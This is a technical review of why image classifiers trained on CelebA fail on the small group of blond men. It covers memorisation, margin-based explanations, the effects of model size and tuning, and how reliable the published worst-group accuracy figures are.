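A penalty on squared weights can encourage a model to use a spurious feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* analyses a linear model in which the label depends only on the core feature, plus random noise. Without a penalty, and with enough data, the model's expected reliance on the spurious feature is zero. With a penalty, the model does rely on it, and at the penalty strength that gives the lowest ordinary test loss, a stronger penalty would increase that reliance. The likely reason is that the penalty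 is smaller when the model spreads a prediction over several features. A weight of 1 on the core feature adds 1 to the penalty, while weights of 0.5 on each of two features add 0.5 in total. If the two features usually agree, spreading the weight barely changes most predictions, but it makes them worse for the people whose features disagree.

Sagawa and colleagues tried this on CelebA by making the penalty 1,000 times as strong as the usual setting. The ERM network then had these accuracies:

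| | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 95.7% | 40.4% |
| Test set | 95.8% | 37.8% |

Worst-group accuracy is almost as low on the training set as on the test set, so the network failed to fit most blond men during training, rather than fitting them and then failing on new ones. Its training accuracy on this group is 40.4%, which means it misclassified about 830 of the 1,387 blond men. Those errors lower average accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points, although they are about 12% of all its training errors.

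The network could still fit blond men under the penalty. When Sagawa and colleagues kept the same penalty but minimised the worst group's loss instead of the average, the network classified at least 93.4% of every group correctly in training. Average training accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 95.0%. With the usual, much weaker penalty, ERM involved no such trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy in training. The network classified at least 99.9% of every group correctly in training, but still misclassified most blond men in the test set.

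## Why do models that fit every training image still fail on the small group?

When Sagawa and colleagues trained their 2019 ERM network with the usual weak penalty on its weights, it misclassified at most one or two of the 1,387 blond men in the training set. It classified only 74 of the 180 blond men in the test set correctly. Average accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points between training and testing, while accuracy on blond men fell by almost 59.

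A trade-off between groups cannot explain the failure. Losses are never negative, and blond men have a weight of 0.0085 in the overall average training loss, so their average loss is at most the overall average divided by 0.0085. If the overall average is 0.0001, theirs is at most 0.012. A network that fits every training image therefore has a training loss close to zero on the worst group too, which leaves group DRO almost nothing to improve. With the same weak penalty, group DRO also ended at 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group.

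The failure must lie in generalisation, meaning how well patterns learned from the training photographs carry over to new ones. Models tend to generalise worse on small groups. Sagawa and colleagues use $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ as a rough estimate of the gap between a group's training and test loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the group's size. With CelebA's counts, the gap for blond men would be about seven times the gap for non-blond women.

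Scarcity explains only part of the failure. A network can learn what blond hair looks like from the 22,880 photographs of blond women. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on 1,387 photographs from each group, and it misclassified no more than 15.1% of any group. The same type of network, trained by ERM on the full dataset, misclassified more than half of its worst group. Both training sets contained the same number of blond men, so adding about 157,000 photographs of other people caused the additional errors.

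### Memorising the exceptions

A network with enough weights can fit a training photograph using features it shares with other photographs, such as hair colour, or details unique to it, such as an unusual pattern of pixels in the background. Using unique details is called memorisation, which lowers the training error but does not help with new photographs.

A large network can reach zero training error in many ways. It could classify everyone by their hair and memorise the photographs in which the hair is misleading, or it could use gender wherever gender predicts the label and memorise the people who break the pattern. In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training tends towards the solution that requires the least memorisation. If that solution uses gender, the network will classify the blond men in the training set correctly because it has memorised them, but it will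 misclassify many new ones.

This explanation needs modifying for CelebA. A network that labelled all women blond and all men not blond would have to memorise 71,629 non-blond women as well as the blond men. More plausibly, the network judges women by their hair and needs much stronger evidence to call a man blond. Most of the additional exceptions would then be blond men.

The 2019 networks trained with the very strong penalty could not fit every photograph, so their training errors give a rough idea of how much memorisation a model avoids by neglecting blond men. The ERM network misclassified about 7,000 training photographs. The group DRO network, which did far better on blond men, misclassified about 8,100. Neglecting blond men therefore left about 1,100 fewer exceptions. The comparison is only suggestive, because group DRO does not minimise the total number of errors.

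Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of model size directly. They trained ResNet-10, a small image network with ten layers, at widths from 1 to 96, where a greater width means more pattern detectors in each layer. They did not use plain ERM for this experiment. They divided each photograph's loss by its group's share of the training set, $\hat p_g$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

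This reweighted loss gives all four groups equal influence, so one blond man counts as much as about 52 non-blond women. At width 1, the network still misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. As the width grew, the training error fell to zero and the average test error also fell, but the worst-group test error rose above 60%.

The small network had too little capacity to memorise the 1,387 men, so it could lower their heavily weighted loss only by learning patterns that also work on new photographs. The wide networks could lower the same loss by memorising the men.

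With plain ERM, worst-group test error was above 50% at every width, so extra width did not create the failure in standard training. Small networks probably fail on blond men because they cannot fit all the training data, whereas large networks probably fit the training images of blond men in a way that does not generalise.

The number of weights doesn't by itself determine how well a model does on the worst group either. When Sagawa and colleagues repeated the reweighted experiment with a much stronger penalty, the wide networks no longer reached zero training error and did much better on the worst group, although the best result on CelebA still came from a small network.

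### What makes the shortcut cheaper

Real photographs differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. One group might have more wrong labels, for instance. Sagawa and colleagues therefore built an artificial dataset in which the groups differ only in the label $y$ and the attribute $a$, each either $+1$ or $-1$. It has 3,000 training points, and in 90% of them $a=y$. Each point consists of 100 core numbers and 100 spurious ones:

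$$x_{\text{core}}\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y\mathbf 1,\ \sigma^2_{\text{core}}I),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\mid a\sim\mathcal N(a\mathbf 1,\ \sigma^2_{\text{spu}}I).$$

Each core number equals the label plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}=100$, and each spurious number equals the attribute plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}=1$. Averaging all 100 core numbers gives the correct label about 84% of the time, while averaging the spurious numbers gives the correct attribute almost every time.

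With these settings, a model that relies on the core numbers gets about 16% of the points wrong, so it has to memorise roughly 480 points, while one that relies on the spurious numbers has to memorise only the 300 minority points.

The models first passed each point through a fixed set of random transformations, and training adjusted only the weights on the results, again with the reweighted loss. More transformations made the model larger. The lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the points. For very large models, worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, although their average error was lower. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious numbers with pure noise, large models had the lowest worst-group error.

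They then varied two properties of the data:

- **Majority share**, $p_{\text{maj}}$, is the proportion of points with $a=y$. The higher it was, the more harm large size did. At 50%, where the attribute reveals nothing about the label, large models beat all the small ones on the worst group. A model using the attribute would then have 1,500 exceptions to memorise instead of 300.
- **Relative informativeness**, $r=\sigma^2_{\text{core}}/\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$, measures how clear the spurious numbers are compared with the core ones. It was 100 in the main experiment. Large size did harm only once this ratio was about 1 or more, and more harm as it rose.

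Large models did worse on the minority only when the majority share was high enough and the spurious numbers were informative enough.

CelebA as a whole follows its pattern much less often than the simulated data do, but among men alone, predicting "not blond" is right 98% of the time. Gender is probably also easier to tell from a photograph than the exact shade of hair, which would put CelebA on the harmful side of the second condition too.

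Sagawa and colleagues also proved a result for a simpler linear model, with one core number, one spurious number and a large number $N$ of pure noise features. Such a model can memorise a point by placing weight on that point's own noise, which hardly affects any other point. Many sets of weights $w$ fit the data, and training tends towards the one with the smallest sum of squares, $\lVert w\rVert^2$. They compare solutions that ignore the core number with solutions that ignore the spurious one:

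$$\lVert w_{\text{use spurious}}\rVert^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},\qquad \lVert w_{\text{use core}}\rVert^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

The $\gamma$s are constants, and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the total variance of the noise features. The bound for the best model using the spurious number grows only with the number of minority points, $n_{\min}$. Any model using the core number must memorise a fixed fraction of all $n$ points, because the core number is noisy in every group. When the minority is small enough, the model using the spurious number has smaller weights than any model using the core number.

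Under the theorem's conditions, a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two-thirds of the worst group, while a model without noise features can misclassify less than a quarter of it. These conditions are extreme, requiring the majority to outnumber the minority by at least 2,000 to 1, so the theorem proves that the mechanism can occur but does not predict how large its effect is in CelebA.

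### Maximising the margin

Suppose that hair colour determined the label perfectly. A network could then reach zero training error from hair alone, and using gender as a shortcut would not reduce the number of exceptions it had to memorise, because there would be none. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that standard training can rely on the shortcut even then.

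Their examples have this form:

$$x=[\,Bz,\ y,\ \delta\,],\qquad \Pr(z=y)=\rho,\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,I_{d-2}).$$

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first entry of the input $x$ is $Bz$, where $B>1$ and $z$ is a shortcut that agrees with the label in a fraction $\rho$ of cases. The second entry is the label itself, so it is a perfect stable feature. The remaining $d-2$ entries are noise.

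Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 such examples, with $d=300$, $B=10$ and $\rho=0.9$, and tested it on 1,000 examples with $\rho=0.1$, where the shortcut was usually wrong. A model using only the second entry would have classified every example correctly. Their model classified all the training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. Its test accuracy was about 90% when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% when it did not.

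The reason lies in the loss. Write $m=y\,w^\top x$ for an example's margin, which is positive when the model classifies it correctly and larger when the model is more confident. Cross-entropy is then $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which gets ever closer to zero as $m$ grows but never reaches it. Even after the model has classified everything correctly, larger weights reduce the loss further. As training continues, the relative sizes of the weights approach those of the solution to

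$$\min_w\ \lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,w^\top x_i\ge 1\ \text{for every training example } i.$$

This is called the max-margin solution, because it makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given overall size.

An invented example shows why fitting the training data with the smallest possible $\lVert w\rVert^2$ can favour the shortcut. Suppose $B=10$, with 1,000 noise entries and 1,000 training examples, and the shortcut is wrong for only 10 of those examples. Using the stable entry to give every example a margin of 1 takes a weight of 1, so $\lVert w\rVert^2=1$. The shortcut's values are ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 is enough for the other 990 examples and adds only 0.01 to $\lVert w\rVert^2$. The 10 exceptions then have a margin of $-1$, and each needs another 2 from its noise. With 1,000 noise entries, that adds about 0.004 per exception,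 bringing the total to about 0.05. Chance overlaps between the noise of different examples raise the total, but it stays well below 1.

Puli and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes this general. Let $k$ be the number of training examples in which the shortcut is wrong, and let $w_z^*$ and $w_y^*$ be the max-margin weights on the shortcut and the stable entry. There are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that, for all

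$$n>N_0,\qquad 0<k<\frac{n}{10},\qquad d\ge C_1k\log(3n),\qquad B>C_2\sqrt{d/k},$$

the inequality $Bw_z^*>w_y^*$ holds with probability at least $1-1/(3n)$. In words, if exceptions are rare, there is enough noise to memorise them with, and the shortcut is large enough in scale, then the shortcut influences the model's output more than the stable feature does. For a new exception the two pull in opposite directions and the shortcut wins on average, so accuracy on such examples is at most 50%.

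None of these conditions requires more weights than training examples, so shortcut learning can occur without overparameterisation. The experiment had 300 weights for 1,000 examples, and a corollary proves the same result for $d<n$ when $k$ is small enough. The model still needs enough noise entries, relative to the number of exceptions, to memorise them.

Puli and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the loss. Their alternative losses stop rewarding a margin once it passes a threshold, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. In the linear task with $d<n$, they prove that a model can have equal margins on all training examples only if it uses the stable entry alone. On several image and language tasks, the new losses reduced reliance on shortcuts without using group labels in training. This is good evidence that the form of the loss contributes to the problem.

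### How far the two accounts agree

| | Memorisation (2020) | Margin (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | Noisy, so using it also requires memorisation | Perfect, so using it requires none |
| Main reason the shortcut wins | It leaves fewer examples to memorise | It needs much smaller weights |
| More weights than training examples | Part of the theory | Not required |
| How the model fits the exceptions | Through noise | Through noise |

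The two accounts have more in common than the later paper's title suggests. In both linear theories, training favours the smallest weights that fit every example, and memorising the exceptions adds little to the size of the weights because there are few of them. The theories differ mainly on whether the core feature is ambiguous or is enough to determine the label. CelebA probably contains both borderline shades of blond and plainly blond men whom a network could classify by their hair alone.

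Both theories describe where training would end if it went on forever, but in practice it stops much earlier. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained the final layer of networks on CelebA and other datasets, and found that it had not reached the max-margin solution even after ten times the usual number of steps. They also found that on CelebA, a group's smallest margin correlated only moderately with its test accuracy, at around 0.5. They studied a retrained final layer, not a whole network in its original training, but their results are a reason to doubt that the max-margin solution describes real classifiers exactly.

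Cross-entropy is not essential to the problem. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* studies squared loss, which penalises the squared difference between output and label and does not reward ever larger margins. With enough data, its linear model relies on the spurious feature on average only if there is a penalty on the weights, as explained earlier. But the paper also proves that a very large random-features model, similar to the one in the simulation above, behaves like a linear model with an effective penalty of

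$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n}+\frac{\lambda}{p}\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the actual penalty, $n$ the number of examples, $p$ the number of trained weights, and $d$ the number of entries in each of the core and spurious parts. The constants $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the model's transformation, respectively. If $\lambda=0$, the first term remains, so the large model relies on the spurious feature as if it had been trained with a penalty. In an experiment with 2,000 examples, the model clearly relied on the spurious feature when its transformation was strongly nonlinear, and hardly at all when it was nearly linear.

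The first term does not depend on $p$, so once a model is much larger than the dataset, enlarging it further should not increase this effect. That is compatible with ERM's poor results at every width, although the paper tested its theory on coloured digits and on pictures of boats and trucks, not on faces.

### What the trained features contain

Most of an image network's layers convert a photograph into a list of numbers, called features. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to classify the photograph as "blond" or "not blond". A network could fail on blond men because its features do not record their hair colour, or because the final layer gives the wrong weight to features that do.

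Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, examined the features of an ERM network trained to recognise blond hair. They sorted the training photographs into eight clusters of similar features, without using any labels. Of these photographs, 97.0% had their cluster's most common hair label and 97.3% had its most common gender. A single cluster of all CelebA's training photographs would already give 85% for hair, because most people in them are not blond, but only 58% for gender. The features therefore separate women from men very clearly, although nobody trained the network to do so. Some of this may come from its earlier training on ImageNet.

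The features also contain enough information about hair to classify most blond men correctly. Le and colleagues took an ERM network with 49.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA and retrained only its final layer on data with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3%, even though the features had not changed. In another test, they removed about half of the network's weights and fine-tuned the rest, reaching 89.7%. That result is harder to interpret because fine-tuning also changes the features.

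This kind of retraining needs very few photographs. Hill and colleagues set aside half of the CelebA validation set for it, which would contain only about 90 blond men. So few examples could hardly teach a network to recognise hair colour from scratch. Like earlier researchers, Hill and colleagues attribute the failure to a final layer that relies too heavily on the spurious features.

This failure fits well with memorisation. When predicting blond hair, the final layer can give a large negative weight to features that indicate a man, and the model can still classify the blond men in the training set correctly by using details peculiar to their photographs. A new photograph of a blond man gets the same negative contribution but lacks the memorised details that would offset it.

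Hill and colleagues first suspected a different mechanism, neural collapse, but found no strong evidence of it within the usual training time, or even after three times as many steps. In neural collapse, the features of all examples with the same label can shrink towards a single point during very long training. For blond people, that point would mostly reflect women, and the final layer would never be trained to handle the greater variety in new photographs. Hill and colleagues also found that the features were spread about as widely in training photographs as in new ones.

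They then varied the balance between minority and majority groups in both stages of training. Retraining the final layer clearly helped only when the new data were better balanced than the original training data, and not when new photographs came in the same proportions. So the final layer appears to learn the imbalance of whatever data it is trained on.

The features of blond men may have a weakness of their own. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, measured how widely each group's features spread around their average. For each label they compared the variance in the direction of greatest spread:

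$$\rho^{(y)}=\frac{\lambda_1(\text{smaller group with label }y)}{\lambda_1(\text{larger group with label }y)}.$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is that largest variance. On CelebA the ratio was at least 1 in all but one run, even though training used equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. The label with the higher ratio also consistently had the larger accuracy gap between women and men.

In *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, a master's thesis at Georgia Tech, Zhang (2025) interprets a high ratio as a sign that the smaller group forms a looser cluster, which is harder for a single linear layer to classify correctly. This is plausible but rests on a correlation. The photographs of blond men might also be more varied, or more of them might be mislabeled.

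### Are larger models worse?

The width experiment used a reweighted loss and networks much smaller than those now in use, whereas most researchers today start from a pretrained model, one that has already learned general visual features from another dataset. The experiment therefore doesn't show that larger models are worse for minority groups in general.

LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a more recent image network pretrained on ImageNet. According to Zhang, who worked on the same experiments, the sizes ranged from 3.4 million to 88 million weights. When the researchers balanced blond and non-blond people with a suitable method, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose with model size and kept rising after the models were large enough to fit every training photograph. On the three datasets where some labels were much more common than others, including CelebA, larger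 models did no better on the worst group, and sometimes did worse, when trained without balancing or with an unsuitable method. On the fourth dataset, which already had equal numbers for each label, larger models did much better without any balancing.

The architecture also mattered. Class balancing considerably raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA for ResNets, an older family of networks, but larger ResNets gained no more from it than smaller ones. Increasing the size of ConvNeXt-V2 did not solve the problem either. With the best balancing method, the 88-million-weight version reached only 74.1% accuracy on the worst group.

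Zhang's thesis gives more figures for the effect of model size, though not for CelebA. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.2% for the smallest ConvNeXt-V2 to 81.1% for the largest, with a training method that combines discarding and resampling examples. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, scaling up language models raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 percentage points with balancing, but could lower it by more than 10 without. The thesis draws on the two papers by LaBonte, Hill and their colleagues, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

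Pretraining does not prevent memorisation. LaBonte and colleagues trained a pretrained network on CelebA, sampling photographs of blond people more often instead of discarding non-blond ones. Its worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on. They believe it overfitted to the blond men, whose few photographs appeared repeatedly in training. They trained for about three times as many steps as usual, and stopping at the right time appeared to avoid the collapse.

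These results show that larger models are not always worse. A larger network can memorise more, but pretrained features may make hair colour easier for it to use. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the balance of the data, the architecture and the length of training.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* examines models that match pictures with written descriptions and have no training on the CelebA task. Their accuracy is still typically lowest for blond men, and memorising CelebA's 1,387 training images of blond men cannot be the cause, because the models were not fitted to them. They may have learned a similar association from their own captioned training pictures, or the photographs and labels of blond men may be difficult for any model.

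## How large is the accuracy gap, and why do published figures differ?

Published worst-group accuracies for ERM on the blond-hair task range from 25% to almost 80%. Where papers also report average accuracy, it lies between 94.6% and 95.9%. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can therefore be as large as 70 percentage points. It could be as small as 15 if the network with the highest worst-group accuracy has an average in the same range.

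Recent papers usually report an ERM result as the baseline for a new method. The table lists baselines from two such papers, *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026), alongside the older results. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and ± gives the spread between repeated training runs.

| Source | Training | Final model chosen by | Average | Worst group |
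|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 50 epochs, usual penalty | End of training | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | Penalty 1,000 times as strong | End of training | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 1 epoch | End of training | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 3 penalties | Worst-group validation accuracy | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Idrissi and colleagues, 2022 | 50 random settings | Worst-group validation accuracy | – | 79.7 ± 3.7% |
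| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | 16 random settings | Worst-class validation accuracy | – | 57.6 ± 0.8% |
| Puli and colleagues, 2023 | 8 settings | Worst-group validation accuracy | – | 72.8 ± 9.4% |
| Puli and colleagues, 2023 | 8 settings | Class-balanced validation accuracy | – | 57.5 ± 5.8% |
| *ExMap*, 2024 | Baseline, possibly reprinted | – | 95.9% | 41.1% |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Baseline, probably reprinted | – | 95.6% | 47.2% |
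| *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, 2026 | Baseline, probably reprinted | – | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, 2026 | Baseline, possibly reprinted | – | 94.9 ± 0.3% | 47.7 ± 2.1% |

The type of model explains little of the variation in published figures, because Sagawa, Idrissi, Puli and their colleagues all started from ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet.

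Some papers change the task, so their results don't belong in the table. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses photographs reduced to 128 by 128 pixels and groups subsampled to chosen sizes. The CelebA* dataset of Yazdan Parast and colleagues has a test set with only 100 photographs per group.

### Old figures in new papers

Most of the recent baselines in which ERM gets a little under half of blond men right are probably not new measurements. Li and colleagues and *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* both report exactly 95.60% and 47.20%. The test set contains 180 blond men, so accuracy on them moves in steps of 0.56 points. Since 84 correct answers make 46.67% and 85 make 47.22%, a new run would presumably have given 47.22%. Both papers most likely took 47.2% from an older source that rounded to one decimal place, and added a zero.

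*ExMap* reports the same 41.1% as the 2019 experiment, though with a different average, and takes some of its other baselines from earlier work. The 47.7% in the optimal transport paper is within a tenth of a point of a 2019 figure, and it is unclear whether it comes from a new run. The range is still plausible for a lightly tuned network. An ERM network that Le and colleagues used in 2024 had 49.7%.

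Both papers that report the 47.20% figure also swapped the two attributes, training the network to predict gender, with hair colour as the attribute that should not matter. Their ERM results differ on this task. Li and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 90.56% (98.60% on average), and *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* reports 87.22% (98.64% on average). The worst-group figures correspond to 163 and 157 correct answers out of 180, so blond men are presumably the worst group again.

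The swapped task, predicting "Male" instead of "blond", uses the same photographs and the same four group sizes, but the network misclassifies only about one in ten blond men. This task is easier because the training set has 16 blond women for every blond man, compared with 48 non-blond men for every blond man. The "Male" label is also usually much clearer from a face than the "blond" label is from hair. A network can evidently do fairly well on a group of 1,387 photographs.

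### Which settings the researchers tried

Group labels in the validation set are not enough to produce a high score. Sagawa and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues both picked the network with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, but they got 47.8% and 79.7%, respectively, because they picked from different ranges of networks.

Sagawa and colleagues tried three strengths of penalty on the weights, each paired with one learning rate (the size of each training step). Idrissi and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, penalty and batch size, and ran each combination five times for 60 epochs. Their best combination used a learning rate of 0.0001, a penalty of 0.1 and batches of 128 images, and its performance peaked after about 40 epochs.

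These settings are close to those of the strong-penalty run of 2019, which reached only 37.8%. The 2019 run used the same penalty and batch size, but its learning rate was 0.00001, a tenth as large. That difference, together with the choice of epoch, seems to account for about 40 points. The rest of Idrissi and colleagues' search supports this explanation. Their five best settings all had a penalty of 0.1 and batches of 128, with a learning rate of 0.0001 or 0.001, and reached worst-group test accuracies of 75.4% to 80.8%.

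Puli and colleagues ran ERM with two learning rates and four penalties, and only two of the eight combinations gave a worst-group accuracy above 60%. The best ERM network came from a run with the larger learning rate, after 13 of 20 epochs, and beat another combination by 20 points. Their own loss functions, described in the previous section, stayed above 70% in all eight combinations.

They explain this through the margin. Large steps combined with a strong penalty make training unstable, which stops the network from becoming ever more confident. The winning network had a loss of about 0.4 on both training and test photographs. That corresponds to a probability of 67% for the correct label, so the network was far from certain even about photographs it had trained on. The explanation would also account for the low figures of 2019, because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately used the highest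 learning rates at which training remained stable. But the evidence for it is a comparison of loss curves from two runs, and none of these papers reports an experiment that varied the instability alone.

Even with good settings, ERM's result depends on chance. Puli and colleagues trained each network twice, with different random seeds. A standard deviation of 9.4 points between two runs means their results were 13 or 19 points apart, depending on which formula for standard deviation the researchers used.

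One epoch of training was far too short in the 2019 experiment, but stopping before the end helped in the later searches. Idrissi and colleagues measured the combined effect of stopping time and penalty by considering only networks trained to the end with a weak penalty. This restriction lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy by an average of 9.4 points across CelebA, Waterbirds and two text datasets.

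### Choosing a network without group labels

In a second test, Idrissi and colleagues chose among the same networks by average validation accuracy, as someone without group labels would. ERM's average over the four datasets fell 15.6 points, from 73.5% to 57.9%. They give no separate figure for CelebA, but Puli and colleagues found a similar drop there, from 72.8% with group labels in the validation set to 57.5% without them.

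Average accuracy is a poor guide to the gap between groups because blond men barely affect it. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) gives the number of validation photographs in each group: 8,535 non-blond women, 8,276 non-blond men, 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men. Raising accuracy on blond men from 41% to 80% would add 71 correct answers, or 0.36 points of average accuracy. If the error rate on non-blond people rose by less than half a point, it would cancel that gain.

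Labels for hair colour alone recover part of the loss. Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training, with each rule using only the class labels of the validation set. They measured how far each rule fell short of an ideal one that always stopped at the best worst-group accuracy. These are the shortfalls on CelebA, averaged over many training methods and not only ERM:

| Stop when this is best | Worst-group accuracy lost (points) |
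|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average of the two classes' accuracies) | 4.4 ± 5.4 |
| Accuracy on the worse class | 5.0 ± 6.3 |
| Difference between the classes' accuracies | 6.1 ± 9.1 |
| AUROC (how well the model ranks blond people above others) | 12.2 ± 10.3 |
| F1 score (a mixture of precision and recall) on the worse class | 13.4 ± 10.4 |
| Average accuracy | 18.6 ± 12.0 |

The three best rules all weight the blond and non-blond classes equally, although the blond class is far smaller. Blond men make up 0.9% of the validation set but 6% of its blond people, so their weight in balanced accuracy is 3%. Such rules also favour networks that predict blond more readily, which helps blond men even though the rules cannot separate them from other blond people. The large ± values mean that the loss of accuracy varied widely between models.

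Across six datasets, accuracy on the worse class was the best rule, losing only 1.8 points on average. It lost the most on CelebA.

Yang and colleagues used the same criterion to choose the settings of their ERM network, and got 57.6%. Puli and colleagues used balanced accuracy and got 57.5%. The figures are so close partly by luck, given the spread between Puli's two runs, but both describe the realistic case of a researcher who tunes carefully and knows the hair colours but not the genders. The experiments that gave 73% and 80% also ignored gender in training, but the researchers used the gender labels of all 19,867 validation photographs to choose the network. Those results show that ERM can produce a much better network, but someone unaware of the problem would not necessarily end up with it.

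### How precise the figures are

All of these percentages rest on 180 test photographs. In the 2019 experiment, 41.1% means 74 correct answers. If we treat the photographs as independent draws from a larger population of such pictures, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.411\times 0.589}{180}}\approx 0.037,$$

or 3.7 points. A 95% interval then runs from about 34% to 48%. Sagawa and colleagues print the same kind of error, also 3.7 points, beside their 47.8%. The ± 3.7 of Idrissi and colleagues is the same number by coincidence. It describes how much the result changed when they trained again, and would not shrink if the test set were larger.

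The photographs are not independent, because the same man can appear in several of them. If a network fails on one picture of him, it will probably fail on others. Suppose that each man has $m$ photographs and that the results for any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard error then grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With five photographs per man and a correlation of 0.5 (both values invented), the factor is 1.7. The standard error becomes 6.4 points, and the interval runs from about 29% to 54%. In the most extreme case, the test set would contain only nine men with twenty photographs each, and the network would classify either all or none of each man's photographs correctly. The standard error would be 16 points.

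Small differences between papers therefore mean little. The difference between 41.1% and 47.8% amounts to twelve photographs. The difference between 41.1% and 79.7% amounts to about 69, which is roughly eight standard errors if the photographs are independent and nearly five with the invented values above. Random choice of test photographs can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Comparing two networks photograph by photograph would be more exact, since everyone uses the same 180, but it requires the individual predictions, not just the percentages.

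The validation set has only 182 blond men, so its worst-group accuracy is about as uncertain as the test figure. Researchers use it to compare many networks. Fifty settings with 60 epochs each give 3,000 candidates, before counting repeated runs. Some of the top network's validation score will be due to luck. This can lead researchers to choose a network that isn't the best, but it doesn't inflate the test result, which comes from photographs of different people. Sagawa and colleagues expected tuning to be harder and noisier on a skewed validation set.

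### Which errors the network makes

The 2019 network labelled 106 of the 180 blond men "not blond", the only possible error with two labels. *ExMap* attributes such errors to a learned shortcut, in which a network treats being a man as a sign of not having blond hair. Its evidence is heatmaps that mark the parts of a photograph that count for or against a prediction. In its example of a blond man, the face counts against "blond".

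The published averages also limit how badly the network can have done on everyone else. An average accuracy of 94.8% on 19,962 test photographs means about 1,040 errors. After subtracting the 106 blond men, about 930 are left for the other three groups. Yazdan Parast and colleagues give 2,480 as the number of blond women in the test set, which leaves 17,302 non-blond people. If all the remaining errors had fallen on a single row of the following table, accuracy in that row would be at the minimum shown:

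| | Test photographs | Usual penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 180 | 41.1% | 37.8% |
| Blond women | 2,480 | At least 62% | At least 70% |
| Non-blond women and men | 17,302 | At least 94.5% | At least 95.7% |

These bounds also show how far the two networks are from equalized odds. The true positive rates for blond women and blond men differ by at least 21 points with the usual penalty and at least 32 with the strong penalty. The gap is this small only if the network never labels a non-blond person blond, which is unlikely. Each time it does, there is one fewer error among blond women, so the gap widens, to at most 59 points with the usual penalty and 62 with the strong one.

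With the usual penalty, the network misclassified at most 5.5% of non-blond people, so the false positive rates for non-blond women and men can't differ as much. The violation therefore lies mainly in how often the network recognises blond hair.

### When better worst-group accuracy means worse precision

Accuracy on blond men is a form of recall, the share of blond men whom the network labels blond. It does not measure precision, the share of people labelled blond who are blond. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision on the datasets plotted, and the relation was strong and nearly linear. But accuracy on a test set with equal groups rose with worst-group accuracy.

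In CelebA, the simplest way to find more blond men is to lower the threshold for predicting "blond", but this also mislabels more people who are not blond. Non-blond people outnumber blond people in the test set by more than six to one. If the error rate on them rises by one percentage point, 173 more photographs are wrongly labeled "blond", almost as many as there are blond men in the test set.

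The results of Sagawa and colleagues imply that precision for "blond" was at least 73% for one of their ERM networks and at most 68% for a group DRO network in the same comparison. The ERM network with 47.8% accuracy on the worst group averaged 94.9% overall, which is about 1,020 errors. At least 94 of these were blond men it missed, so at most about 925 were non-blond people it labeled blond. The group DRO network reached 88.9% on the worst group and 92.9% on average, which is about 1,420 errors. No group had an error rate above 11.1%, so it missed at most 295 blond people, and at least 1,100 of its errors were false "blond" labels.

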